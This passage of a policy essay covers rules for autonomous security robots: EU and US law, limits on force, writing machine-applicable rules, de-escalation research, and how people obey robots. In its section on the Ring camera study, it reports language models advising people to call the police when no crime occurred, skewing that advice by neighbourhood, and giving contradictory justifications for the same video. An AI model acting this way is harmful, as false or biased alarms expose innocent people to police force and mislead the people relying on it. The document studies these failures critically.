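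For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, reject its output and stop it. The Act also requires logs. But a robot that orders people out of a station for "unusual behaviour" could fall outside all these duties, because the law-enforcement category depends more on what a system infers about a person than on what it may do next. The robot's operator should apply Article 14 anyway, because the classification does not make the people the robot orders out any safer.

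Article 50 imposes a separate duty, whether or not a system is high-risk. Suppliers must design AI that interacts directly with people so that it tells them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Systems that the law authorises to detect or prevent crime are exempt. People can see that a guard robot is a robot, but they may not know whether software or a remote employee is speaking. Keller believed that a person was talking to him, while the company said it was a recording. The robot should therefore say who or what is speaking, and say so again when the speaker changes.

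The law firm Cobalt notes that the European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not postpone the disclosure duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment did move the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that buys a robot with face recognition in 2027 should therefore write the Annex III duties into the contract.

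### American rules on police robots

American rules on police robots concentrate on weapons. In 2016, Dallas police used a remotely controlled robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. In 2022, San Francisco's police asked for permission to send robots with explosives against violent or armed suspects when lives were at risk, though they did not plan to fit the robots with guns. The city's Board of Supervisors agreed, then reversed itself a week later after protests, according to Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022). It banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

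The issue had reached the board because a California law requires police departments to list their military-style equipment and get explicit approval for its use. The same process led police in Oakland to drop a plan for robots with shotguns and choose pepper spray instead. Supporters of San Francisco's original policy said nothing substantive had changed in the week between the votes, while opponents said the public had had too little time to comment.

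The ban is still in the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, which states that "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." The policy limits the department's ground robots to listed situations, such as critical incidents and checks on suspicious devices, and requires trained operators and a log of every deployment. Because the robots are all remotely controlled, the policy governs what officers may do with them. It would need additions to govern a robot that chooses its own responses.

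A broader proposal, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444*, would make it a crime to build, sell or operate a robot with a weapon, including a chemical irritant. It would also forbid anyone to use a robot to threaten a crime, harass a person or physically restrain them. Police could use armed robots to deal with explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, but the bill has no exception allowing them to restrain people with robots. Anyone harmed could sue, and police would have to report each use of an armed robot.

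The Massachusetts House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), and by June 2026 it was before a Senate committee. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a similar bill in 2024 because he thought it would prevent useful police work. Whether or not the Massachusetts bill becomes law, its clause on restraint is worth copying into a contract because it would cover an unarmed robot that pins someone against a wall.

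### Should a machine ever use force?

The case for letting a machine use force is strongest in an attack where people will die before the police arrive. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg (2025) asked 150 male volunteers, mostly in their twenties, to play a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School. Each had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as possible. The volunteers were split into five groups of 30. In four groups, two robots, one on each floor, tried to get in the shooter's way. The fifth group faced no robots.

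| Robots' behaviour | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robots | 35.2 |
| Raced to where the shooter was heading | 32.1 |
| The same, with siren and lights | 29.2 |
| The same, with siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 |
| Followed five metres behind, with siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 |

The best combination reduced the number of victims by 46.6%, a result that remained statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses. Smoke seems to have accounted for most of the reduction. Neither adding a siren and lights nor racing at the shooter instead of following him significantly changed the number of victims. A robot might therefore save lives mainly by obscuring the attacker's view, without touching anyone.

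The simulation favored the robots. They always knew where the shooter was, moved 30% faster than he walked and had no sensor errors. None of the volunteers had time to learn how to beat them, but a real attacker might do so by studying the school's system. McClurg also leaves open whether smoke would slow the escape of the people it was supposed to protect.

Some American schools are about to try using drones flown by human pilots to stop shooters. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) describes a plan to install 39 drones at Deltona High School in Florida. When a staff member presses an alarm button, pilots in Texas would fly the drones at the attacker, aiming to reach him within 15 seconds. The drones can make piercing noises, fire pepper balls and ram people. *Schools Test Nonlethal Drones to Counter Active Shooters* (Campus Security Today, 2026) lists trials in Florida, Georgia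 and Colorado. When Blad wrote, no school had used the drones in a real shooting. The drones cannot open closed doors, and Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that the idea rests on wrong assumptions about how attacks unfold.

School shootings are rare, which is a reason to keep the human pilot. Blad reports 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in the United States between January and late May 2026. The country has roughly 100,000 public schools, so an automatic system that wrongly attacked someone once every ten years in each school would do so about 10,000 times a year. A pilot can look through the drone's camera before firing and might see that a pupil is holding a bag of crisps, not a gun, although 15 seconds leaves little time to look.

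In *"Hands Up, Don't Shoot!"* (2016), the philosopher Peter Asaro opposed giving police robots the power to use violent force. A robot might learn to recognise raised hands, but the law also requires subtler judgments about whether a threat is real and immediate and how much force would be proportionate. In *Policing Police Robots* (2016), the law professor Elizabeth Joh saw possible benefits, since robots could keep officers out of danger and might make arrests safer for suspects. But she asked how the rules on reasonable force should apply when no officer is at risk.

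Police officers often justify force by saying that they feared for their lives. A machine has no life to defend, so a robot under attack can retreat or be broken and replaced. Self-defence therefore cannot justify a robot's use of force, but the law also allows people to use force to protect others, which is the purpose of the school drones. In such cases the argument has to be about reliability and time, because there would be a strong case for letting a robot intervene if it could identify an attacker perfectly.

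Sending a machine may also make people more willing to use force. The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* warns that robots let officers kill "impersonally and at a distance", which makes them more likely to do so. The opposite is also plausible, because an officer who is safe can wait longer before using force. A department could test which effect is stronger by comparing how often officers use force in similar incidents with and without a robot. The UN Human Rights Committee has already ruled out policing crowds with weapons that can kill without meaningful human control.

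People may also have a right to use force against the robot. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) explains that American law generally allows self-defence when a person reasonably believes, even mistakenly, that physical harm is imminent and responds in proportion. Because a robot is property, destroying it may be proportionate even when the threat is fairly small. Being filmed by a robot does not justify force, since courts have not accepted an invasion of privacy as grounds for self-defence.

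Zhu and colleagues imagine a robot that follows a tired person home at night, keeping what its software treats as a polite distance, and then speeds up to overtake. They think the person could be justified in attacking it. They are engineers applying general principles to invented cases, so a court might disagree. Still, they recommend that companies announce that a person's safety always comes before the robot's. For the station robot, this means backing away when someone hits it and never treating the blow as a reason to escalate.

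### Limits for the station robot

The station robot will probably never meet a school shooter, and it has no equipment that would stop one. Letting it use force would therefore have almost no benefit, and every false alarm could injure someone. Requiring approval for the middle levels would take little of an operator's time because the robot should need them only occasionally. If it asked permission 60 times a month to order someone out and 30 times to call the police, and each request took an operator three minutes, approvals would take about nine minutes a day, compared with three hours to review every encounter.

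The limits below split the power to summon in two, because a needless ambulance and a needless police response carry very different risks.

| Level | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Alone, without face recognition | Staff need the pictures, but identifying people brings far heavier legal duties |
| Help | Alone | The man on the floor can refuse, and a needless offer costs him little |
| Warn | Alone, inside the station and only about its published rules | A mistaken warning is easy to correct, but the station has no authority over the street |
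| Exclude | With approval, and an employee speaks the order | He may be ill, and the byelaw refers to an authorised person |
| Summon an ambulance or station guards | Alone, while alerting the control room | Delay could kill him, and staff can cancel a mistaken call |
| Summon the police | With approval | Most weapon alerts are false, and officers may arrive ready to use force |
| Penalise | Forbidden | The robot cannot tell illness from defiance reliably enough, and a fine can wait for a human |
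| Use physical force | Forbidden, including blocking an exit | The robot has no life to defend and could injure or unlawfully detain him |

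## Writing the rules it applies

The station robot may warn people on its own, but only about the station's published rules, so somebody has to write rules that a machine can apply. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule in this narrow sense, such as "no one here after 23:00", depends on facts its author specified in advance. A standard, such as "no one behaving suspiciously", leaves whoever applies it to decide which facts matter.

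Anyone with a watch can obey the rule and check whether the robot applied it correctly. But the rule covers a woman who got off a late train and is still carrying a pram up the stairs at 23:02, while a man who tries every office door at 22:30 doesn't break it. Under the standard, whoever applies it could stop the man and leave the woman alone if they have good judgment, but nobody can know in advance what will look suspicious to a guard or a language model.

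Both wordings require someone to use discretion. Whoever writes the rule uses most of it in choosing 23:00 over midnight and deciding whether "here" includes the stairs, while the standard leaves nearly all of it to the guard or the model on the night.

Bovens and Zouridis expected if/then laws to be easy to automate. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) report in *Code-ifying the Law* that governments do tend to automate rules and leave vaguer standards to people. This division assumes that programmers can turn a clear rule into code without making policy.

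### One speed limit, 52 programs

A speed limit seems like the easiest rule to automate. Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti and John Nelson of the US military academy at West Point tested this with the law professor Woodrow Hartzog by giving 52 programmers the same task. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at West Point. They had two weeks to write programs that issued mock tickets, using the speed limits and the speeds that a Toyota Prius had recorded on a commute.

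One group was told to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, along with a spoken briefing on it.

*Strict-ish liability?*, in Practical Ethics, reports that the number of tickets for the same hour of driving ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) later reported that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in that hour, on a route with at most two police cars on any day and often none.

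A simplified example shows how competent programmers can differ so much. Suppose a car spends ten minutes in a 30 mph zone while a sensor records its speed once a second. The car does 33 mph except at four separate moments, when a single reading drops to 29. A program that treats every reading above the limit as an offence issues 596 tickets. One that treats each unbroken run of such readings as a single offence issues five, and one that allows a margin of 5 mph issues none.

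The speed limit doesn't settle any of these choices, because lawmakers wrote it for an officer who takes one reading and stops one car. Practical Ethics adds that hills pushed the Prius over the limit even when its cruise control was set exactly to it, which is a good reason to allow a margin. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The remaining programmer wanted a secret exemption for herself, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

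The experiment used students and a single trip, so professionals might differ less. But a rule against sitting on the platform for more than ten minutes raises similar questions, such as whether the clock restarts when somebody stands up to stretch, and whether the robot may warn the same person again after eleven minutes and again after twelve. The researchers advised against leaving such details to an outside contractor, because settling them requires the authority to make rules.

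Even a law that prescribes a calculation may not fully specify it. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applied Italy's electoral law to data from the 2022 general election and concluded that the text does not determine which function a program should compute.

Adding a lawyer to the team may not prevent legal errors. Escher and colleagues asked fifteen teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that would tell ordinary people how the law applied to them. Nine teams had only computer science students, and six paired a computer science student with a senior law student. Even the teams with a law student mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice and made the law look stricter than it was, and the participants did not notice the errors.

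*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) summarises an earlier study of the Australian Copyright Act, in which coders with legal training produced different versions unless they first agreed on the key terms. The station's lawyer, guards and programmers should therefore agree on what "here", "remain" and "refuse" mean before anyone writes code.

### How a timer came to define loitering

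In 2026 a camera tower told a man not to loiter while he waited outside a Chicago 7-Eleven for his fiancée to buy a drink. By his account, in Motor1's *Man Waits For Fiance In 7-Eleven Parking Lot*, the tower was silent for the first five minutes, then turned on a small white light and spoke after he sat down. More than 427,000 people watched his video, and many commenters objected that waiting for a customer is not loitering.

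The tower was a type made by LiveView Technologies (LVT), whose talking cameras also warn people about dumping and trespassing. The company told Motor1 that its units can detect behaviour such as pacing between parked cars, or staying in a zone after hours or beyond a set time. Customers choose the behaviours, draw the zones, set the timer and decide when it runs. LVT's product page, *Eliminate Trespassing with Targeted AI Deterrence*, gives a sample warning that describes a person's jacket and trousers, states that "loitering is not allowed in this area" and asks the person to move along.

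With such settings, loitering means staying inside a shape on a screen for longer than a set number of minutes, during hours the customer has selected. The Chicago ordinance that the Supreme Court struck down in 1999 at least took account of whether a person had an apparent purpose. This man had an obvious one, but a timer measures only how long he stayed. The shop's settings are not public, so the timer may have run out, the software may have reacted to his sitting down, or an operator may have spoken, since the units allow that too.

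A shop can use evidence to decide how long people may wait in its car park before they are warned. Suppose that 200 people a day wait there for somebody inside. Thirty of them wait for more than five minutes, and none for more than twenty. Two other people come each day to sell drugs and stay for an hour. A five-minute timer would warn 32 people, 30 of whom were doing nothing wrong. A twenty-minute timer would warn only the two dealers, but it would warn them fifteen minutes later.

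The schedule matters as much. LVT suggests turning on the loitering timer only after business hours, which would have spared the man because the shop was open. But a shop that never closes would need another way to separate shoppers from loiterers, such as excluding the spaces nearest the door from the zone. LVT also offers a log of its warnings as proof that a customer's investment works. Unless somebody checks the video, the customer could mistake a warning to a waiting fiancé for a success.

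### "Should the police be called?"

An owner who finds timers too crude can give a language model a standard and let it judge. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) tested this in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, using 928 Amazon Ring home camera videos that users in the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas had posted on Ring's Neighbors app in 2019. Each video showed one person, and paid annotators recorded what that person did. They saw a theft or a break-in in 365 videos. In the other 563, the person waited at the door, left or talked to the resident.

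The researchers showed up to ten frames of each video to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet and described the subject as "an unfamiliar person near someone's home". They asked either "Is there a crime happening?", a question of fact, or "Should the police be called?", which requires a judgment about what people should do. They asked each question three times per video, which gave 2,784 responses from each model.

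| Question | Model | Yes | No | Ambiguous | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime? | GPT-4 | 10 | 1,992 | 0 | 782 |
| Crime? | Gemini | 0 | 266 | 2,518 | 0 |
| Crime? | Claude | 337 | 1,605 | 842 | 0 |
| Police? | GPT-4 | 109 | 429 | 0 | 2,246 |
| Police? | Gemini | 1,284 | 1,131 | 369 | 0 |
| Police? | Claude | 1,237 | 317 | 1,230 | 0 |

Advice to call the police appeared in 1,284 of Gemini's responses (46%), even though no response stated that a crime was happening. The two can be consistent, because Gemini's answers about crime were usually ambiguous, and a resident who can't tell whether a stranger is breaking in may sensibly call the police.

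The false alarms are harder to defend. When the video showed no crime, Gemini advised calling the police 38.5% of the time and Claude 43.0%. GPT-4 did so in 11.9% of the cases where it gave an answer. Claude advised calling the police for only about 47% of the videos that did show a crime, so its advice hardly depended on whether there had been one. If 1,950 of the station robot's 2,000 monthly encounters involved no crime, at Gemini's rate it would needlessly recommend calling the police about 750 times a month, or 25 times a day.

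GPT-4 described one video of a visitor waiting at a door differently depending on what the researchers asked. When they asked about crime, it described a person standing there and reading some papers. When they asked about the police, it described someone "suspiciously lingering" and going through what looked like another person's mail.

Each model usually gave the same type of answer when the researchers repeated a question about the same video. A vendor could therefore run a demonstration three times and get the same result, even if its model treats similar visitors differently. The models often disagreed with one another, as GPT-4 and Claude did on 76.8% of the videos compared.

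The models also responded differently to different neighbourhoods, although the researchers had not told them where the videos came from. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police where more of the residents were white, after controlling for the activity, the time of day, the person's skin tone and gender, and other features of the area. Claude showed the same tendency, but its result was not statistically significant.

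Without those controls, the pattern looks different. When there was no crime, all three models recommended the police at similar rates in majority-white areas and elsewhere. When there was a crime, Gemini recommended the police in 64.7% of cases in majority-white areas and 51.8% elsewhere. So the same model could seem to over-police minority neighbourhoods or under-protect them, depending on the comparison. The GPT-4 result is also less certain because it rests on only the 257 videos for which the model did not always refuse.

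No model was significantly more likely to recommend calling the police for people with darker skin, so a test for that bias alone would have missed the neighbourhood effect. Together, the recorded factors explained between 10% and 37% of the variation in the models' advice. The rest was discretion by Pepinsky's definition. Some of it may have been reasonable, since the annotators did not record clothing, facial expressions or speech. The researchers did not ask humans the same questions, so the study cannot show whether the models were worse than residents or police officers.

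These models are now very old, and nobody appears to have published a study that directly repeats the test with current ones. A 2026 survey of the field by Song, Han and Goodman, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, still cites the Ring study as its evidence that models apply social norms inconsistently. The nearest newer test is *EgoNormia* (2025), which asked models 1,853 multiple-choice questions about what a person should do in videos filmed from that person's viewpoint. The best model scored 54%, against 92% for humans. Current models would probably do better on both tests, but an operator would have to test them on video from its own site to find out how much better.

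Newer surveillance research has focused on recognising events, and its prompts show how easily a vague standard can enter a system. One prompt in *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) told the model to use its "own knowledge of what constitutes deviant behavior" and reply with a single digit, without revealing its reasoning. Another listed categories such as fighting and arson.

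A list can also have gaps. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025) made models choose the most likely of 14 classes, which included "Normal" but not "unclear" or "ill". A model using that list would have to class the man on the station floor as normal or as part of a crime, an arrest, an explosion or a road accident.

### Bias and mercy

Supporters of automation argue that a machine can remove the prejudices of individual officers. As evidence of such prejudice, they can cite *High-Frequency Location Data Show That Race Affects the Likelihood of Being Stopped* (List, Brandon and colleagues, 2023), which found that a driver's race affects the chance of being stopped and fined for speeding. A camera that fines every car above a set speed does not take the driver's race into account, though officials still choose which roads get cameras.

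Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can make enforcement more consistent and less biased, but they object that it also removes mercy and context. Legislators wrote many laws assuming that the police would catch only some offenders and let some of those go, so perfect enforcement makes these laws harsher than intended. A driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital may have a legal defence of necessity, but a speed sensor doesn't detect the passenger.

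They therefore want to preserve some inefficiency. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that a government that automates one of these should keep human judgment in another. For example, people should review the offences that cameras find and hear appeals against the penalties that machines issue.

The weakness of this proposal is that human mercy can be unfair. Suppose officers stop 100 speeding drivers, 50 local and 50 from elsewhere, and let off 30 of the locals but only 10 of the others. A camera that fines all 100 treats them equally but punishes 40 more people. A camera that sends everyone a warning for a first offence treats them equally and leniently. Designers can build mercy into a rule this way when they know in advance which facts deserve it. The driver with the dying passenger still needs a person who can listen and cancel the fine.

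Hartzog and colleagues also assumed that automated systems would be completely predictable and poor at handling context. Language models have weakened both assumptions. A model might detect that the man on the floor is clutching his chest, which a timer could not do. But the Ring study suggests a model that uses context may also be influenced by the neighbourhood, so giving it a vague standard could bring back the bias that automation was supposed to remove.

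### Four ways to specify discretion

Fixed rules are the easiest to test. A programmer can write "if a person is on the platform after closing, announce that the station is closed", then check every branch. Fixed rules suit limits that should always hold, such as never blocking an exit, but they do badly in cases nobody listed.

A ranked list of principles covers more cases. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. A robot must not harm people or let them come to harm through inaction, must obey orders unless this conflicts with the first law, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. Google DeepMind's *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) developed a modern version called a robot constitution, a set of written principles that a model consults when it judges what a robot should do. The researchers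 generated constitutions automatically and tested them on a set of safety questions called ASIMOV. They also had software amend both generated and human-written constitutions, which could bring the models' answers closer to the desired ones.

The amendments tended to make the constitutions more general, which helps with unforeseen situations but moves the text from rules towards standards. Ranking the principles also doesn't specify how much evidence each one needs. "Prevent harm" may rank above "clear the station", but if any chance of harm were enough, the robot would call an ambulance for almost everyone who sat down. The ranking doesn't settle whether a 2% chance of a stroke justifies the call.

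Worked precedents address this with examples. The operator writes up past or imagined encounters with the right response to each, and the software retrieves the most similar ones when a new encounter begins. *EgoNormia* found that retrieving such examples improved the models' answers about norms. But the software may match cases on the wrong feature, and give a man the response that suited an earlier man just because both wore torn coats. Precedents taken from guards' old records would also carry over the guards' prejudices.

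The last method gives the robot a list of permitted responses and requires a reason for each choice. The robot might have to record what it saw, which part of the rule applies and why a milder response would not be enough. Staff can then compare the reason with the video. But GPT-4's two accounts of the visitor at the door show that a model can produce a plausible reason for either answer. The robot should therefore record the observable facts before it considers a response, and ordinary software should reject any choice for which a required fact is missing.

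A guard robot needs fixed rules to set its limits and the menu to govern its choices within them. It also needs a few precedents to show what words like "refuse" mean in practice, and a short ranking to settle conflicts, with life and health above the goal of an empty station.

### A rule for someone who does not leave

The rule below is a sample for the station robot. It keeps to the robot's limits, so an employee uses the robot's speaker to ask people to leave. The times and distances are starting points that the operator should test.

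1. Purpose. Staff need to empty the station safely so that they can lock it. The robot does not punish anyone or defend the railway's authority.
2. When the rule applies. The published closing time has passed, an employee has asked the person to leave, and the person is still inside the public area three minutes later.
3. Evidence needed. The robot has a recording of the request and has kept the same person in view since then. To report a refusal, it also needs a sign that the person understood, such as a reply or a shake of the head. Without that sign, it reports "may not have heard or understood". Clothing, luggage, skin colour and earlier visits are not evidence of refusal.
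4. Exceptions. The rule does not apply to anyone who may be ill, injured or unable to move, who may be a child, or who is taking part in a protest. It also does not apply to a person who is heading for an exit, however slowly, who is waiting for a delayed train or for assistance, or who would face danger outside. The robot reports the possible exception, and an employee decides what to do.
5. Permitted responses. The robot may wait, offer help, or say once more that the station is closed and where the open exit is. It may call a station guard, or an ambulance if the person may be ill, and it alerts the control room when it does either. It may ask the control room to call the police only if the person is hurting or threatening somebody. Silence, insults, filming and blows to the robot do not count. For each response, the robot records the facts it relied on and why a milder response would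 not do.
6. Stopping point. The robot stops asking after one reminder, or ten minutes after the employee's request if that comes sooner. It then calls a guard, moves at least four metres away, leaves the route to the exit clear and waits. It does not follow anyone out of the station. Reaching the stopping point is not a reason to call the police.

If the man on the floor is deaf or wearing headphones, he will probably give no sign that he understood the robot, so it cannot report him as defiant. A guard comes and can touch his shoulder or write him a note. If he is drunk and swears at the robot, he has shown that he heard something, but he may still be too ill to move. If he says he is waiting for a friend and will not leave, he has refused, but a guard still comes rather than a police officer.

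The exception for anyone who "may be ill" is a standard inside the rule. It has to be, because no list of symptoms would be complete, but it is also the part people will disagree about most. Unless the operator clarifies it, the software will determine what it means in practice without anyone noticing. Before the robot goes into service, the operator can give five employees the rule and 20 written cases and ask each of them separately what the robot should do. The cases they disagree about will show which words need a definition or a precedent.

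The operator should also control who can edit the numbers. If a technician shortened three minutes to one, perhaps to get the doors locked sooner, the machine would enforce the rule against people who are still packing their bags. Only the station manager should be able to make that change, and should record the date and the reason in writing.

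## Approaching and speaking to people

The sample rule lets the station robot offer help to the man on the floor and remind him once that the station is closed. It doesn't specify how fast the robot should approach him, where it should stop or what it should say. Most of the good evidence on these choices comes from police training, because several forces have tested their training in randomised trials.

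### De-escalation as a procedure

The Police Executive Research Forum, an American association of police leaders, developed a course called ICAT (Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics). It prepares officers to deal with people without guns who are behaving erratically, perhaps because of mental illness, drugs or a crisis. CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training* describes the course's seven modules. Officers learn a five-step decision-making model, the signs that a person is in crisis, and how to listen to understand instead of just waiting to reply. They also learn to take a "tactical pause" to plan when it is safe, and to keep a "reactionary gap", enough distance to react if the person attacks.

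A guard robot can follow a procedure based on the same ideas. The version below is for one adult or a small group, because crowds and children need different handling. Its distances and times are again only starting points.

1. Assess. Before it moves, the robot looks for injuries, signs of illness, weapons, companions and the person's route to an exit.
2. Keep a distance. It approaches from where the person can see it, no faster than a slow walk, and stops about three metres away without blocking the route out.
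3. Slow down. It says one thing at a time, then waits at least ten seconds for an answer.
4. Explain. It says what is speaking and why it has come.
5. Listen. It asks a question whose answer can change what happens next. "My sister's train is late" and "leave me alone" call for different responses.
6. Offer a way out. It names something the person can do now without losing face, such as using an open exit or waiting somewhere warmer.
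7. Reassess. After each answer or silence, it returns to the first step. If the person is becoming more agitated, the robot backs away and a human takes over.

A robot can wait more easily than an officer, who may be afraid or have another call to attend. If the station robot spent an extra five minutes with each of 60 people a month who were slow to leave, it would use only five hours of its time. Staff who want to lock up and go home would also have to wait, so the operator should tell them in advance that this is part of the job.

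### Trials in Louisville and Indianapolis

Police in Louisville, Kentucky, gave the two-day ICAT course to 1,049 officers between February and November 2019. Robin Engel and colleagues turned the rollout into an experiment by sorting the nine patrol divisions into three comparable groups and training the groups in random order, so that the divisions still waiting could serve as a comparison. Engel told the Police Executive Research Forum that pairing a trained officer with an untrained one would have contaminated the results, which is a good reason to train whole divisions together.

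Officers used force against about 28% fewer people after the training, compared with officers in divisions that had not yet had it. Injuries to members of the public fell by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%. Louisville's officers used force against 458 people in 2018, so a 28% reduction would spare about 128 people a year.

However, nine divisions is a small number to randomise, and from late November 2019 no untrained division was left for comparison. The figures came from the department's own reports, which excluded simple holds that injured nobody and did not measure how serious the injuries were. The last weeks of the study also fell in the first months of the pandemic.

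A replication in Indianapolis makes the result more credible. *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (2025) reports on a shortened, eight-hour course for 1,563 officers. The number of people subjected to force fell by 19.6% and the number injured by 25.2%. Officers' attitudes improved right after the course, but many of those gains faded. A robot's instructions will not fade with time, although a software update could change them suddenly.

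Neither trial tested the parts of the course separately. A robot can easily copy the officers' distance and patience, but it may get much less of the benefit if their skill at reading a distressed person mattered more. The station robot also uses no force, so its operator should instead count how many encounters end in a call to the police and how many people get hurt.

### Procedural justice

A guard can be calm and still treat people unfairly. Procedural justice means treating people respectfully and neutrally, listening to them, and explaining decisions. Researchers usually add that people must be able to see that the officer's motives are trustworthy. The theory predicts that people who feel fairly treated are more likely to accept a decision they dislike, see the authority as legitimate, and obey the law later.

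In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) tested a five-day course in procedural justice with 28 officers in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They matched the officers in pairs and drew lots to decide which of each pair would take the course. They also divided 120 crime hot spots, residential street segments with a lot of crime, between the trained officers and the others. The experiment ran for nine months in each city, and observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts.

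The trained officers were more respectful and neutral and gave people more chance to speak. Their average score for disrespect was about a seventh of the other officers' score. They made over 60% fewer arrests, yet recorded crime on their streets fell by 14% relative to the other streets. Fewer arrests could have lowered the crime figures directly, since an arrest usually produces a crime report. But the fall was, if anything, larger in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests anyway. Calls from the public about crime did not change significantly.

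Residents of the trained officers' streets were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used too much force. Their views on whether the police were fair or legitimate did not differ from those of other residents, so the trial is stronger evidence for the training than for the theory. These views may not have differed because the trained officers provided only about half to three-fifths of the police time on their streets. A polite robot would have the same problem in a station where passengers also meet rude guards.

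The course can also work in a very different police force. *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors* (Canales, 2025) found, in a trial with 1,854 officers in Mexico City, that procedural justice training had positive effects on every measure of the model.

### Two trials of prepared wording

Most talking cameras and simple robots only deliver lines that somebody has written for them. Police in Queensland, Australia, tested a similar approach at 60 roadblocks where officers gave drivers random breath tests. According to CrimeSolutions' *Queensland (Australia) Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, officers at 30 of the roadblocks did the usual test, which took less than 20 seconds. At the other 30, chosen at random, officers carried a card with a longer script. They told drivers that the stop was random, explained the danger of drink-driving, asked for views on police work and thanked them.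 Officers could adapt the words but had to cover all four elements of procedural justice, and a supervisor checked that they did.

Drivers who heard the longer script thought the police fairer and were more satisfied, but the differences were small. *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (2012) reports a standardised difference of 0.18 for satisfaction and 0.07 for how far drivers said they had complied. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, 0.18 means a random driver from the script group would be more satisfied than a random driver from the other group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the script had no effect. Drivers returned only 13.2% of the 21,000 surveys.

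In the script group, 17.4% of drivers also said the stop had changed their views of the police, compared with 12.5% of the others. This result is nearly useless because the survey did not ask whether their views had improved.

*Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) describes an unsuccessful attempt to repeat the experiment in Scotland, with 20 road policing units during a winter safety campaign. Scottish officers had objected to a fixed script, so half the units got a checklist of messages to convey in their own words at each stop, and a leaflet to give the driver. Satisfaction and perceived fairness rose in the comparison areas but not in the checklist areas. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, and only 6.6% of drivers returned the survey, so chance may explain it, but there was no sign that the checklist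 helped.

In their usual stops, Scottish officers already explained themselves and reassured nervous drivers, and at least 80% of drivers answered each question about the stop positively. The ordinary Queensland test, by contrast, involved hardly any conversation. MacQueen and Bradford suggested that the checklist might have made stops too long or made the officers sound bureaucratic.

MacQueen and Bradford then held group interviews with the officers. Their 2016 paper, *Where did it all go wrong?*, reported that poor communication had left officers confused about the trial's purpose. Many were already unhappy about a reorganisation of the police, and some did not follow the instructions.

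A robot will not resent its script or skip parts of it, so that explanation for the Scottish result does not apply to machines, but the difference in starting points still matters. Giving a considerate script to a camera that used to play a harsh recorded warning resembles the Queensland card, because almost any courtesy is an improvement. Replacing a guard who chats with passengers and knows the regulars is closer to the Scottish case, and the robot could leave people feeling worse treated even if every line is polite and correct.

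### How people respond to orders from robots

People sometimes obey robots more than they want to. *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments in which about half of the participants carried on with a tedious task at a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. The robot's body and apparent autonomy made no detectable difference, but its perceived authority seemed to matter more.

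Other research on authority has produced conflicting results. In a review of earlier research, McClurg cites an experiment in which people were more likely to comply with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter. In another experiment, by Saunderson and Nejat, people were more likely to comply with a robot that had no authority. Saunderson suggested to Popular Science, in *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, that men in the study may have felt threatened by a robot in charge, but called this explanation a bit speculative.

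The evidence on appearance also conflicts. Agrawal and Williams found that people more often obeyed a robot security guard when they saw it as human-like, but several studies that varied how human a robot looked found no effect on compliance. Obeying the robot may have made people more inclined to describe it as human-like afterwards. This evidence does not justify paying extra for a robot that looks human.

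It is also unclear whether a forceful manner works. *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot* (2018) describes a field experiment with a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms. People who thought the robot was more aggressive were not significantly more or less likely to follow its instructions. But in *Stop Doing it! Approaching Strategy for a Robot to Admonish Pedestrians* (2019), Mizumaru and colleagues found that a firmer approach did help.

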